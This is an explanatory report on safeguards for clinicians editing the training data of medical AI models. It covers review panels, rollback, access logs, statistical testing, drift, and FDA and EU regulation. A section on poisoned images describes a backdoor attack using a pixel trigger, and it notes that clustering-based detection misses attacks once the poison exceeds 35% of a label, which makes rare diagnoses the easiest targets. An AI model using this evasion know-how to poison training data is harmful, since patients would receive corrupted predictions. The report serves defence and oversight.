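Suppose a hospital has a table of 1,000 patients, 60 of whom are over 80. A nurse proposes removing everyone over 80 because their readings look unreliable to her. With all the measures in place, her edit would go through six steps.

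1. The nurse makes the edit on a copy of the data. Access rules stop her if she doesn't work on this model, but they don't stop a thief who has the password of somebody who does.
2. The system warns her about lost records, and if she moved the slider too far by accident, she can correct it. The warning has to count the right thing. If it appears only when an edit removes a tenth of the table, she won't see it, because she is removing 6%. A warning that counted each age group would tell her that she is removing every patient over 80.
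3. An AI expert retrains the model on the edited copy and compares it with the current one. He can reject the edit if errors rise among older patients, or if she tried 15 age limits and kept the luckiest. A sealed test set would help him with the second problem.
4. A panel of colleagues looks at the removed records and her reasons. A doctor from the geriatric ward can reject the edit because the hospital plans to use the model there.
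5. The system locks the approved data and trains the final model on exactly that version, so nobody can alter the table between approval and training. The person responsible for release can still refuse if the model fails its tests.
6. After release, staff monitor the model's errors. If somebody notices more missed diagnoses among older patients, the hospital can return to the previous version.

The panel members should write down their medical opinion of the edit before they see the AI expert's results. Otherwise a higher accuracy score may persuade them that the edit makes medical sense. In *Explanatory Debiasing*, Bhattacharya and colleagues concede that warnings like the one in the second step can't fully eliminate the biases users may introduce, and they strongly recommend a partnership with AI experts as well.

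### Reviewers who share a blind spot

Majority voting works the same way for review panels as it does for labels. If each of three reviewers wrongly approves 20% of harmful edits, a majority approves 10.4% when their errors are independent, but still 20% when they all miss the same ones.

Real panels probably fall in between. The third column of the table assumes that half of each reviewer's errors come from a shared blind spot, which covers 10% of harmful edits, and that the rest are independent. The last column shows how stricter review blocks more good edits, assuming that each reviewer wrongly rejects 20% of them, independently of the others.

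| Who must approve | Harmful edits approved: independent errors | Half shared | All shared | Good edits rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 13.1% | 20% | 10.4% |
| Both of two | 4% | 11.1% | 20% | 36% |
| All three | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% | 48.8% |

Requiring all three reviewers to approve an edit looks very safe if their errors are independent, but it would block nearly half of the good edits. If the reviewers all miss the same 10% of harmful edits, no voting rule can bring the share of harmful edits approved below 10%.

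Adding a different kind of reviewer can help more than adding another of the same kind. Suppose a panel of nurses approves 20% of harmful edits because of a shared blind spot. If an AI expert who misses more, 30%, but for unrelated reasons, must also approve each edit, only 6% of harmful edits get through. This is the best argument for joint oversight and for the advice in *Explanatory Debiasing* to consult experts with varied jobs and experience. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) points out that majority voting on labels assumes that all annotators are equally reliable and that their errors are random.

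Medical reviewers seem to miss the same errors. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, had medical professionals, students training for medical professions and AI researchers look for factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions. When several people read the same section, they all agreed 77% of the time, but they unanimously found an error in only six sections. GPT-5 then flagged 389 sections that none of these readers had marked. Medical experts reviewed 834 doubtful sections, including these, and judged that about 84% contained an error.

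That figure may be too high, because the experts saw only suspicious sections, along with comments pointing to possible errors. When two experts judged the same section, they agreed 81% of the time, which is barely better than chance because nearly every verdict was "error". But even if many of the verdicts were wrong, unanimous approval by the first readers was weak evidence that a section was correct. GPT-5 alone wasn't enough either, since it missed 173 sections that the experts judged wrong.

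Who is on a review panel may matter more than whether it votes or talks until it agrees. *A completely annotated whole slide image dataset of canine breast cancer* (2020) compared two ways of settling labels for dividing cells, discussion between the original pathologists and a deciding vote by a third. The resulting labels differed by only 30 cells, or 0.22%, and models trained and tested on them had F1 scores of 0.790 and 0.791.

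### How review works in practice

The closest thing hospitals have to two-person approval is the rule that two nurses must check certain high-risk medicines. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 14 studies of whether nurses follow this rule. It reports that nurses carried out the required checks for between half and almost all doses, depending on the setting. But adherence can exceed 90% while only about 1% of the checks are fully independent. In a "primed" check, the second nurse confirms what the first has already said, and can easily repeat the first nurse's mistake.

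It isn't clear that double-checking medication prevents errors. Zhao and colleagues cite an earlier review that found only three good studies. One linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses did the checks. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, researchers who observed children's wards called the process "performative at best", partly because staff and time were short. One nurse asked why she should repeat the whole process for a dose that hadn't changed in three shifts. Panels that repeatedly approve similar changes to training data, such as removing outliers, might well feel the same about their reviews.

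Zhao and colleagues recommend reserving the requirement for higher-risk situations and giving staff enough time to do it properly. A steering system could likewise send an edit to the full panel only if the edit drops a variable or removes a large share of any group. The system would have to add up successive edits, because otherwise someone could delete a group a few patients at a time.

Studies of labelling also suggest that review brings only modest gains. In *Quality Assured*, Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024) studied companies that outline surgical instruments in video images, where a second worker reviews each outline and corrects it if necessary. When workers had detailed instructions, review left the typical quality unchanged at two of the four companies and improved it by less than 2% at the others. Most of the severe errors remained. Better instructions for the first worker helped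 more than review did. This suggests that a hospital should tell its nurses what to do about a blood pressure of zero before it pays someone to check their edits. However, all the workers knew that someone would check their outlines, so the study couldn't measure whether this made them more careful.

Several language editions of Wikipedia hold back some edits until an experienced user approves them. Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, studied 17 editions and found that the system was very effective at keeping poor edits from becoming visible, and that people may have overstated its harm to productivity. But a Wikipedia reviewer can often see what is wrong with a sentence by reading it, while the harm from an age limit may show up only in the model's later predictions.

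Testing proposed changes can therefore catch problems that reading them can't. *AskALCF* (2026), a paper on a support system for supercomputer users, tested 12 changes to the system's automated diagnostic against a fixed set of 150 expert labels and rejected nine. The three accepted changes together raised the number of answers that agreed with the experts from 108 to 123. On 52 cases not used to propose or choose the changes, agreement rose from 35 to 40. This is promising but not conclusive. Even if only five answers changed, all for the better, that could be chance, since five coin tosses all land the same way one time in 16. For small gains, the paper recommends a null control, a comparison in which nothing of substance has changed. An AI expert could create one for a steering system by retraining the model several times on the unedited data with different random settings, to see how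 much the score varies without any edits.

Reviewers have little time for this work. *Representation Debiasing of Generated Data Involving Domain Experts* names experts' limited availability as an obstacle to involving them continuously. If three reviewers spend ten minutes on each edit, ten edits take five hours of staff time. Reviewing only the version the nurse wants to keep would take half an hour, but the panel would also need to know how many others she tried.

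Much of the review effort may go into disagreements that don't matter. In *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), two raters judged 500 items about patients with myeloma, a blood cancer, and agreed on 326. An adjudicator settled another 143, but only 12 of those disagreements were clinically significant. In most of the others, the two answers were equivalent or the difference was clinically unimportant. A panel could save time by deciding beforehand which differences are worth a third opinion.

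### Undoing an edit

Returning to an earlier version of the data is technically easy. *Version Control System for Data with MatrixOne* (2026) describes a database that can save, compare and merge versions of a table, or undo a change, in seconds with terabytes of data, whereas the diabetes table would fit in a small spreadsheet.

Keeping the data and the running model consistent is harder. If the hospital restores the old data but leaves the new model running, nothing changes for patients. *RoboLineage* (2026), which manages training data for robots, addresses this by writing a lock before training begins, listing exactly which records the reviewers accepted. It then links each trained model to its lock, its parent model and the version to restore if something goes wrong. Nobody can alter this information afterwards.

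Suppose the nurse's age limit turns out to be harmful after colleagues have made three good edits on top of it. Restoring the version before the limit would erase their edits. Removing only the limit would keep them but produce a combination of data that nobody has tested, so the new model would need another review. *Enhancing Computational Notebooks with Code+Data Space Versioning* (2025) describes a similar choice for data scientists, who can return both their code and their data to an earlier point, or only the data. A steering system should explain this choice in plain words, since a nurse may assume that "undo" affects only her last mistake.

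Rollback also depends on someone noticing the harm. Suppose the age limit raises the error rate among patients over 80 from 20% to 30%, and the hospital uses the model on two such patients a week. The edit would then cause about one extra mistake every five weeks, spread over several doctors. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level, the hospital would need the true diagnoses of about 137 patients. Collecting them would take well over a year, and by then roughly 14 patients would have had a wrong prediction because of the edit.

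Restoring an earlier model doesn't help patients who already received wrong predictions unless the hospital can find them. The hospital should therefore record which model version made each prediction, so that it can run the restored model on the same patients and call back those whose results differ. Reversals also need approval, because an attacker could use one to undo a good correction. In an emergency, the approval could perhaps come afterward.

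### Access limits and logs

A large medical centre has tested monitoring of its staff, though for reading records rather than changing them. Jiang, Culbertson and Bai (2022), in *Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access*, studied 444 employees who had opened patients' records without permission. The centre emailed 219 of them that night to say that the system had identified them. During the seven-month study, 2% of those employees did it again, compared with 40% of those who received no email.

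The log alone did little to stop the second group, so it seems to deter people only when they know that someone reads it. Nearly all the repeat visits were to the same patient's record, which suggests curiosity about a particular person more than a plan to do damage. A determined saboteur might be harder to deter. The monitoring system could also spot misuse by checking whether the employee was part of the patient's care team. A similar check would be less useful in a steering system, where harmful edits usually come from someone with permission to make edits.

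The log does little to deter a thief using a nurse's account, but a message to her after every edit could expose the theft, unless the thief also controls her email. Requiring a second person's approval also helps, because a thief would then need two accounts. In the earlier illustration, a hospital with 30 accounts had a 26% chance of at least one misused account in a year, but only a 3.6% chance of at least two. The 3.6% figure assumes that the cases are independent, but one convincing fake email could capture several passwords at once. Approval also works only if an honest approver would spot the harmful edit.

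### Automated help and a score for side effects

Hybrid steering could give the system and the nurse the work each does well. The system could list every blood pressure of zero and offer to mark them all as missing, while the nurse decides whether a zero for pregnancies is real. Some participants in *Explanatory Debiasing* asked for this kind of help, such as an algorithm that points out suspicious artificial patients. However, people might stop looking for faults that the system hasn't listed. A hospital could measure this by planting a few errors that the algorithm misses and counting how many the nurses find with and without its list.

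Automated checks could also show how an edit affects everyone else. In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight machine-learning researchers and engineers as they tried activation steering, which changes the strength of a model's internal components instead of its training data. All eight corrected both faults they were given in image classifiers, though one fixed the first fault on the fourth attempt without working out its cause. Three worried about unintended effects on other parts of the model, and one asked for "some sort of global score" to help decide whether a local fix was worth its wider effects. The study didn't build or test such a score.

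For the diabetes model, the simplest version would compare the old and new predictions for every patient in the development set. Suppose an edit corrects 27 predictions and spoils 18, for a total score of plus nine. People probably shouldn't accept the edit if 12 of the 18 patients with spoiled predictions are over 80, but most would if they saw only the total score. The display should therefore break the score down by group and list the patients whose predictions got worse, so a nurse can open their records and see what they have in common.

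## Testing a retrained model before and after release

Bhattacharya and colleagues also recommend thorough testing on representative datasets. Whether a dataset is representative depends on where the hospital will use the model. The diabetes table covers only Pima Indian women, so a good score on some of them is weak evidence of how well the model would work in a Slovenian clinic that also treats men. A hospital needs test cases from its own patients, recorded with its own equipment. The simplest way to get a fair sample is to include everyone who came to the clinic between two dates, so that nobody picks out the clearest cases.

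The US regulator, the FDA, asks about the same things in *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), its guidance for makers of AI medical devices who want permission in advance for later changes. Its questions include whether the data cover consecutive cases, how many sites they come from, and whether the mix of ages, sexes and races matches the people on whom doctors will use the device. It also asks how makers will stop exclusions made for data quality from distorting the test. In a steering system, for instance, the age slider must not remove anyone from the test data.

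The diagnoses used to score the model need checking too. If the doctors who supplied them tend to overlook diabetes in the same patients as the model does, the test will count the model's errors as correct predictions.

A clinic that fine-tunes a language model has no set of labelled diagnoses to test it against, so someone has to collect realistic requests and good answers. Ling, Admassu and Rosenthal (2026), in *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement*, tried to reduce that work. They had 411 finance professionals compare and criticise model-written answers to 520 queries, and say whether each query resembled their own work. A language model then revised the answers, and 100 other professionals rated the revised answers higher in a blind survey. Nurses could build a clinic's test set in the same way, though answers revised by one language model may favour other models that write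 like it.

### How many older patients a test needs

Suppose a test set contains 15 older patients, and the model generally gets 20% of such patients wrong. The standard error of the measured error rate is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 15), or about 10 percentage points. The model could easily get as few as one or as many as five of the 15 wrong without being any better or worse than usual.

Now suppose that a nurse's edit has raised the error rate among older patients from 20% to 30%. If the hospital tests the old and new models on separate samples, an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level takes

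(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.1² ≈ 290

older patients for each model, or 580 altogether.

Running both models on the same patients is much more efficient. Patients on whom both models are right, or both wrong, cancel out, and only those whose result changes affect the comparison. If the new model spoils a share b of the old model's results and corrects a share c, the number of patients needed is roughly

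(1.96 + 0.84)² × (b + c) / (b − c)²

In every row of this table, the error rate rises by the same ten points.

| Results spoiled | Results corrected | Older patients needed |
|---|---|---|
| 11% | 1% | 94 |
| 15% | 5% | 157 |
| 24% | 14% | 298 |

The last row is the expected result if the two models' errors are unrelated, and even then the hospital needs only about half of the 580. The first two rows are more realistic because a retrained model usually resembles its predecessor.

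If a tenth of the hospital's patients are older, a random sample would need about 1,570 people to include 157 of them. The hospital can use a smaller sample if it selects older patients more heavily and gives their results a weight of one tenth when calculating the overall error. A hospital that sees ten older patients a week would still need nearly four months to collect 157 new ones, so it can't test a new version to this standard every week, even if the nurse can retrain the model that quickly.

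### Calibration and a rule for rejecting updates

Accuracy measures only whether a prediction falls on the right side of a cut-off. Doctors also need the predicted risks to be *calibrated*, meaning that about 30% of patients with a predicted risk of 30% turn out to have diabetes.

Adding artificial diabetic patients to the training data can double the predicted odds of diabetes for every patient. A patient whose true risk is 60% would then get a prediction of 75%. Both figures are above a 50% cut-off, so accuracy doesn't change in her case, but her doctor might choose a stronger treatment. To check for this, the hospital can group patients by predicted risk and compare each group's average prediction with the share who have the disease. If 100 patients have an average prediction of 75% and only 60 have diabetes, the gap is about three and a half standard errors, which is hard to attribute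 to chance. The hospital should check older and younger patients separately, since predictions that are too high for one group and too low for the other can cancel out in the average.

Before anyone sees the results, the hospital should decide what would make it reject an update. Otherwise people who have worked hard on an edit will tend to find reasons to accept it. The rule also has to put the burden of proof on those who want to accept the update. If the hospital rejected updates only for statistically significant harm, nearly any edit would pass a test on a small group. With 15 older patients, the model's predictions for at least six would have to change from right to wrong, and none the other way, before the harm became significant.

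Under a safer rule, the hospital accepts an update only if the data rule out a serious rise in errors. Suppose it will tolerate a rise of up to five percentage points in the error rate among older patients. If the update leaves their true error rate unchanged but changes whether the prediction is right for 10% of them, the hospital needs about 310 older patients for an 80% chance of approving it. With ten such groups, a harmless update would pass all ten tests only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰, if the results are independent). The hospital should therefore test only a few medically important groups. If it can't collect enough patients from one of them, it could pool data with other hospitals, or keep the old model for that group and release the new one for everyone else.

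The FDA recommends comparing a modified device with the original version as well as the latest one. The comparison with the original catches slow decline. If each update may add one point of error, five updates in a row could add five points without any of them failing its own test. When an update fails for a reason the maker can't resolve, the FDA expects the maker to record the failure and leave the update out. The maker may repeat the test if an investigation shows that the cause was unrelated to the plan. Repeating the test is reasonable after a server crash, but a hospital that can always find an unrelated cause can keep retesting until an update passes by luck.

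After the update passes, the hospital can run it for a few weeks, recording its predictions without showing them to doctors. This would reveal problems that old records might not, such as a laboratory that now reports glucose in different units.

### Looking for poisoned images

Tests on ordinary patients are unlikely to reveal a backdoor, so a tester can also look for traces of the attack in the training data. Two methods from 2018, *spectral signatures* and *activation clustering*, do this using a neural network's activations, the numbers that one of its inner layers produces for each image.

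Spectral signatures work as follows:

1. The tester runs every training image through the trained network and records its activations.
2. For all the images with the same label, such as "pneumonia", she subtracts the label's average activations.
3. She finds the direction in which the remaining values vary most.
4. She measures how far each image lies along that direction and squares the distance. The images with the highest scores are the suspects.

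The idea is that a shared trigger pushes all the poisoned images in the same direction, away from the honest images with that label.

Activation clustering reduces each image's activations to ten numbers and divides the images with each label into two clusters. It flags the smaller cluster if that cluster contains at most 35% of the label's images. Without this limit, the method would flag a cluster for every label, because the algorithm always produces two clusters, even from clean data.

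*Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* combines the two in one score:

score = ½ × (spectral rank within the label, from 0 to 1) + ½ × (1 if flagged, otherwise 0)

An image with a rank of 0.8 scores 0.9 if its cluster is flagged and 0.4 if it isn't. Because a flag adds half a point, flagged images always score at least as high as unflagged ones, and the spectral method mostly determines the order within each group.

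The experiments used 4,708 small chest X-rays, labelled as pneumonia or normal, and 50,000 everyday photographs in ten categories. The simulated attacker added a white 3×3-pixel square to some images and gave them all the same false label. Even with 1% of the images poisoned, the backdoor worked on 98.9% of new X-rays and 91.7% of new photographs that had the square.

The table gives averages over five training runs. The spectral and combined scores are the chance that a random poisoned image ranks above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The clustering column gives the share of poisoned images that the method flagged.

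| Images and share poisoned | Spectral score | Flagged by clustering | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays, 1% | 0.986 | 99.6% | 1.000 |
| X-rays, 5% | 0.940 | 99.8% | 0.999 |
| X-rays, 10% | 0.894 | 99.5% | 0.996 |
| Photographs, 1% | 0.934 | 91.6% | 0.968 |
| Photographs, 5% | 0.811 | 96.0% | 0.963 |
| Photographs, 10% | 0.545 | 0% | 0.545 |

The X-ray results are excellent, but they seem to come mostly from clustering. In one run with 235 poisoned X-rays, clustering found all of them without a false alarm, while the 235 images with the highest spectral scores included only about 73 of the poisoned ones. Flagging only the images that both methods identified reduced the share found from 100% to 61.7%, with no benefit. The paper doesn't show that the combined score is better than clustering alone.

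The failure in the last row probably comes from the 35% limit. The attacker's chosen category had 5,000 photographs and the attack added another 5,000, so half of the category was poisoned and neither cluster was small enough to flag. The paper presents this explanation as unconfirmed and does not explain why the spectral method failed at the same time.

If the clusters separate the clean images from the poisoned ones, an attacker escapes the limit once poisoned images exceed 35% of a label. Rare diagnoses would then be the easiest to attack undetected, because they need the fewest poisoned images. For a diagnosis with 100 honest images, 54 poisoned ones would be enough (54/154 is just over 35%), regardless of the size of the whole dataset.

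Clustering can also flag clean data. In tests on unpoisoned data, it flagged 1,731 photographs in one run and 1,499 in another, but none in the other three runs and no X-rays in any run. The flagged images may have formed a natural subgroup. A hospital that deleted every flagged image could remove examples of a rare form of a disease from its training data, so someone should review the images before deleting them.

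Both methods assume that the tester has the complete training data and access to the network's internal activations. The experiments used a fixed, visible trigger and did not test attacks built to avoid detection. More importantly for steering, the methods can only find suspicious records that are still in the table. If an attacker deletes the records of all older patients, there is no poisoned record to flag, and the tester would have to compare the table with an earlier version to find the deletion.

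The Leuven diabetes models also consist of decision trees, which have no layers of activations. Because their training table is so small, a hospital could instead retrain the model repeatedly, leaving out one account's edits each time, to see whose edits change which patients' predictions. This would show who has influence over the model, but a doctor would still have to judge whether they had misused it.

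### Proven limits on an attacker's damage

Detection can fail, so some researchers try to prove in advance how much damage an attacker could do. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, consider a model that updates whenever a new record arrives. Each record has a fixed probability of coming from an attacker, who can watch how the model changes and use that to choose the next false record. Earlier proofs dealt with attackers who had to prepare all their false records in advance.

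A simplified example shows how the proof works. Suppose a clinic keeps a running estimate of its patients' average glucose. Let θ (theta) be the estimate's current error, and let z be the distance between a new reading and the true average. After each reading, the system updates the estimate:

new θ = (1 − η)θ + ηz

where η (eta) determines how strongly it reacts. True readings have an average z of zero, and the system rejects any reading with a z above a limit r. The expected new error is therefore at most (1 − η)θ + ηεr.

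The analyst then chooses a helper function, λ(θ), which in this case can be θ/η. The expected change in λ at each step is at most −θ + εr. Adding the current error gives

θ + expected change in λ ≤ εr

This holds at every step, whatever the attacker does. Over a long period the rises and falls in λ cancel out, so the average error can't exceed εr. If 2% of readings are false and the limit is 100 units, an attacker can raise the average estimate by at most two units.

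Bose and colleagues apply the same reasoning, with more complex functions, to estimating averages and training linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the variables with a cut-off. Developers can also use the bound to choose safer settings, such as how fast the model learns. In the researchers' tests with 1% to 5% of the data poisoned, three kinds of attack on image classifiers always did less damage than the bound allowed. They also applied the method to a simple model that learns from people's ratings of how helpful a language model's answers are, which is close to the feedback described earlier.

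The guarantee depends on knowing the largest plausible share of false records and on limiting how extreme each record can be. It doesn't yet cover deep neural networks or decision trees. It also suits a stream of individual ratings better than manual steering, where one person can delete half the table at once. The guarantee covers an attacker who targets a particular group, but in the image tests the attacker tried to raise the error for everyone, so those results don't show how much protection a small group would get.

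### After release

A model can get worse without anyone editing it because the world it describes changes, which is known as *drift*. Some drift is visible in the incoming data. For example, a clinic's new glucose meter might read six units too high. If readings normally have a standard deviation of 30, the average of 400 patients has a standard error of only 1.5, so the shift would stand out. Staff can detect this shift without knowing who has diabetes, but they can't detect a change in the disease itself that way. If a new treatment means that high glucose no longer leads to the same outcome, the predictions may go wrong even though the readings look the same as before.

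To find that kind of drift, the hospital has to compare predictions with outcomes, which may take a long time to arrive. If a model predicts who will develop diabetes within five years, the hospital needs five years to check its predictions fully. Results after one year mostly concern people whose disease progressed quickly, and a model could be good at spotting those people but poor at spotting the rest.

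Some outcomes are never recorded because the model's predictions determine who gets tested. Suppose 100 of a clinic's 1,000 patients have undiagnosed diabetes. The model flags 200 people, including 80 of the 100, and doctors send only those 200 for a blood test. The other 20 patients with diabetes are not tested, so their records still show no diabetes. Judged against these records, the model appears to have found every case, although it missed 20 of the 100.

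If the hospital retrains the model on these records, the model learns that patients like those 20 are healthy, and it may miss more of them. This is a *feedback loop*, in which a model's predictions shape the data for its successor. A nurse with a steering interface could strengthen the loop by removing the records of the few such patients who were diagnosed, since they would look like outliers.

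The clinic can break this loop by testing some of the people the model didn't flag. If it tests 80 of those 800 at random, it should find about two of the 20 missed cases, but there is a 12% chance it will find none. With 200 tests it should find about five, and the chance of finding none falls to 0.3%.

Successful treatment can create a different loop. Suppose a group of patients has a 40% risk of diabetes, and the hospital enrols everyone above 30% in a prevention programme that halves the risk. Only 20% of the group then develop diabetes. A model retrained on those outcomes predicts a 20% risk for similar patients, so the hospital stops enrolling them, and their risk goes back to 40%. To avoid this, the hospital has to record who received the programme and account for it when retraining. A nurse may notice the problem sooner than an engineer, because she knows the programme helped keep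 those patients healthy.

The FDA asks makers how they will track adverse events for each version, notice changes in particular groups of patients, and respond to unexpected failures. It also asks whether they have a plan for returning to an earlier version, and whether they will rerun earlier patients' data on an updated model and tell people about differences that matter to their care.

### US rules for changing a medical model

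In the United States, a device maker generally has to apply to the FDA again before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. A predetermined change control plan lets the agency approve a set of future changes at once. In the plan, the maker lists the changes, describes how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks.

The FDA issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025. A summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) lists the same main elements as the earlier text, including sealed test data from several sites, controls on overfitting and criteria for accepting a change. The guidance is not binding, but if a maker departs from an approved plan, the FDA would generally consider the device adulterated and misbranded, and it can take legal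 action.

A change plan can include manual updates, and updates that differ between hospitals if the maker explains which local conditions call for them, so it could allow some steering. But the FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. Retraining on the hospital's new patients with the same eight variables might qualify. Letting a nurse drop any variable or set any age limit probably wouldn't, because nobody could describe the resulting models in advance. In November 2024, an FDA official said the agency had authorised change plans but no adaptive AI devices, according to Healthcare Dive.

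The FDA also asks what would prevent someone from maliciously adding or deleting data to affect performance or introduce bias. A maker that offers manual steering would need a good answer, because manual steering works by deleting data.

The Health Sector Coordinating Council, the coalition behind the November 2025 guidance mentioned earlier, cannot make rules. *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection* reports that the Council's guidance calls for makers to design AI devices with defences against poisoning and corrupted data, and for dedicated plans for responding to such incidents. A hospital's response plan for a steering system might specify who can suspend an account, who can withdraw the model and how doctors will work without it.

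### European rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places most of its duties on the providers of high-risk systems. An AI medical device is high-risk if EU law requires an outside body to assess it. Providers must use training, validation and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, and must look for harmful biases and correct them. They must also protect the system against data poisoning where appropriate and, if it continues to learn after release, reduce the risk of feedback loops.

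These requirements don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists separately. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. It is unclear whether deleting a tenth of the training data changes a model's design. A cautious hospital would assume it can, since the retrained model may treat patients differently even if the surrounding software is unchanged.

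The details for medical devices may change again. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where existing product laws already give equivalent protection, so that some of the AI Act's duties can be limited. The Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would also amend the medical-device rules and the AI Act's list of product laws.

A hospital can't compare a model's error rates between ethnic groups without knowing its patients' ethnicity, which EU law treats as especially sensitive. The 2026 regulation makes such tests easier by letting organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as the systems' providers, process such data to find and correct serious biases. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including artificial data, wouldn't be enough. They must also restrict access to the data and delete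 it once they have corrected the bias. The rule doesn't require users of these systems to carry out such checks.

### When a hospital becomes the maker

Under the AI Act, a hospital that only uses a high-risk system has fewer duties than the company that provides it. The hospital becomes the provider if it makes a *substantial modification* and the system remains high-risk. A substantial modification is a change that the original provider did not plan for in its first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. The hospital also becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, or gives a lower-risk one a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

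Suppose a company sells a diabetes model with a steering interface, and the model's assessment covers retraining on local patients as long as every age group passes a fixed test. A nurse who retrains the model within those limits has not made a substantial modification. But if she removes everyone over 80 from the training data, and the hospital uses the model even though it fails the test for that group, the hospital has probably become the provider, whatever she intended. It would then take over the company's responsibility for risk management, documentation and assessment.

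The 2026 regulation requires the original provider to give a hospital in that position the technical documentation, a description of known weaknesses and enough access to test the system. This doesn't apply if the provider had clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

The rules in the United States are harder to summarise. The FDA addresses its recommendations to manufacturers, a term it defines by reference to several other regulations. US law also excludes some medical software from the definition of a device. If the model is a device and the hospital wants a significant change that the maker's plan doesn't cover, the change will probably need a new application to the FDA. Before a nurse starts retraining the model, the hospital and the maker should agree on who will file the application and who will be responsible for the result.
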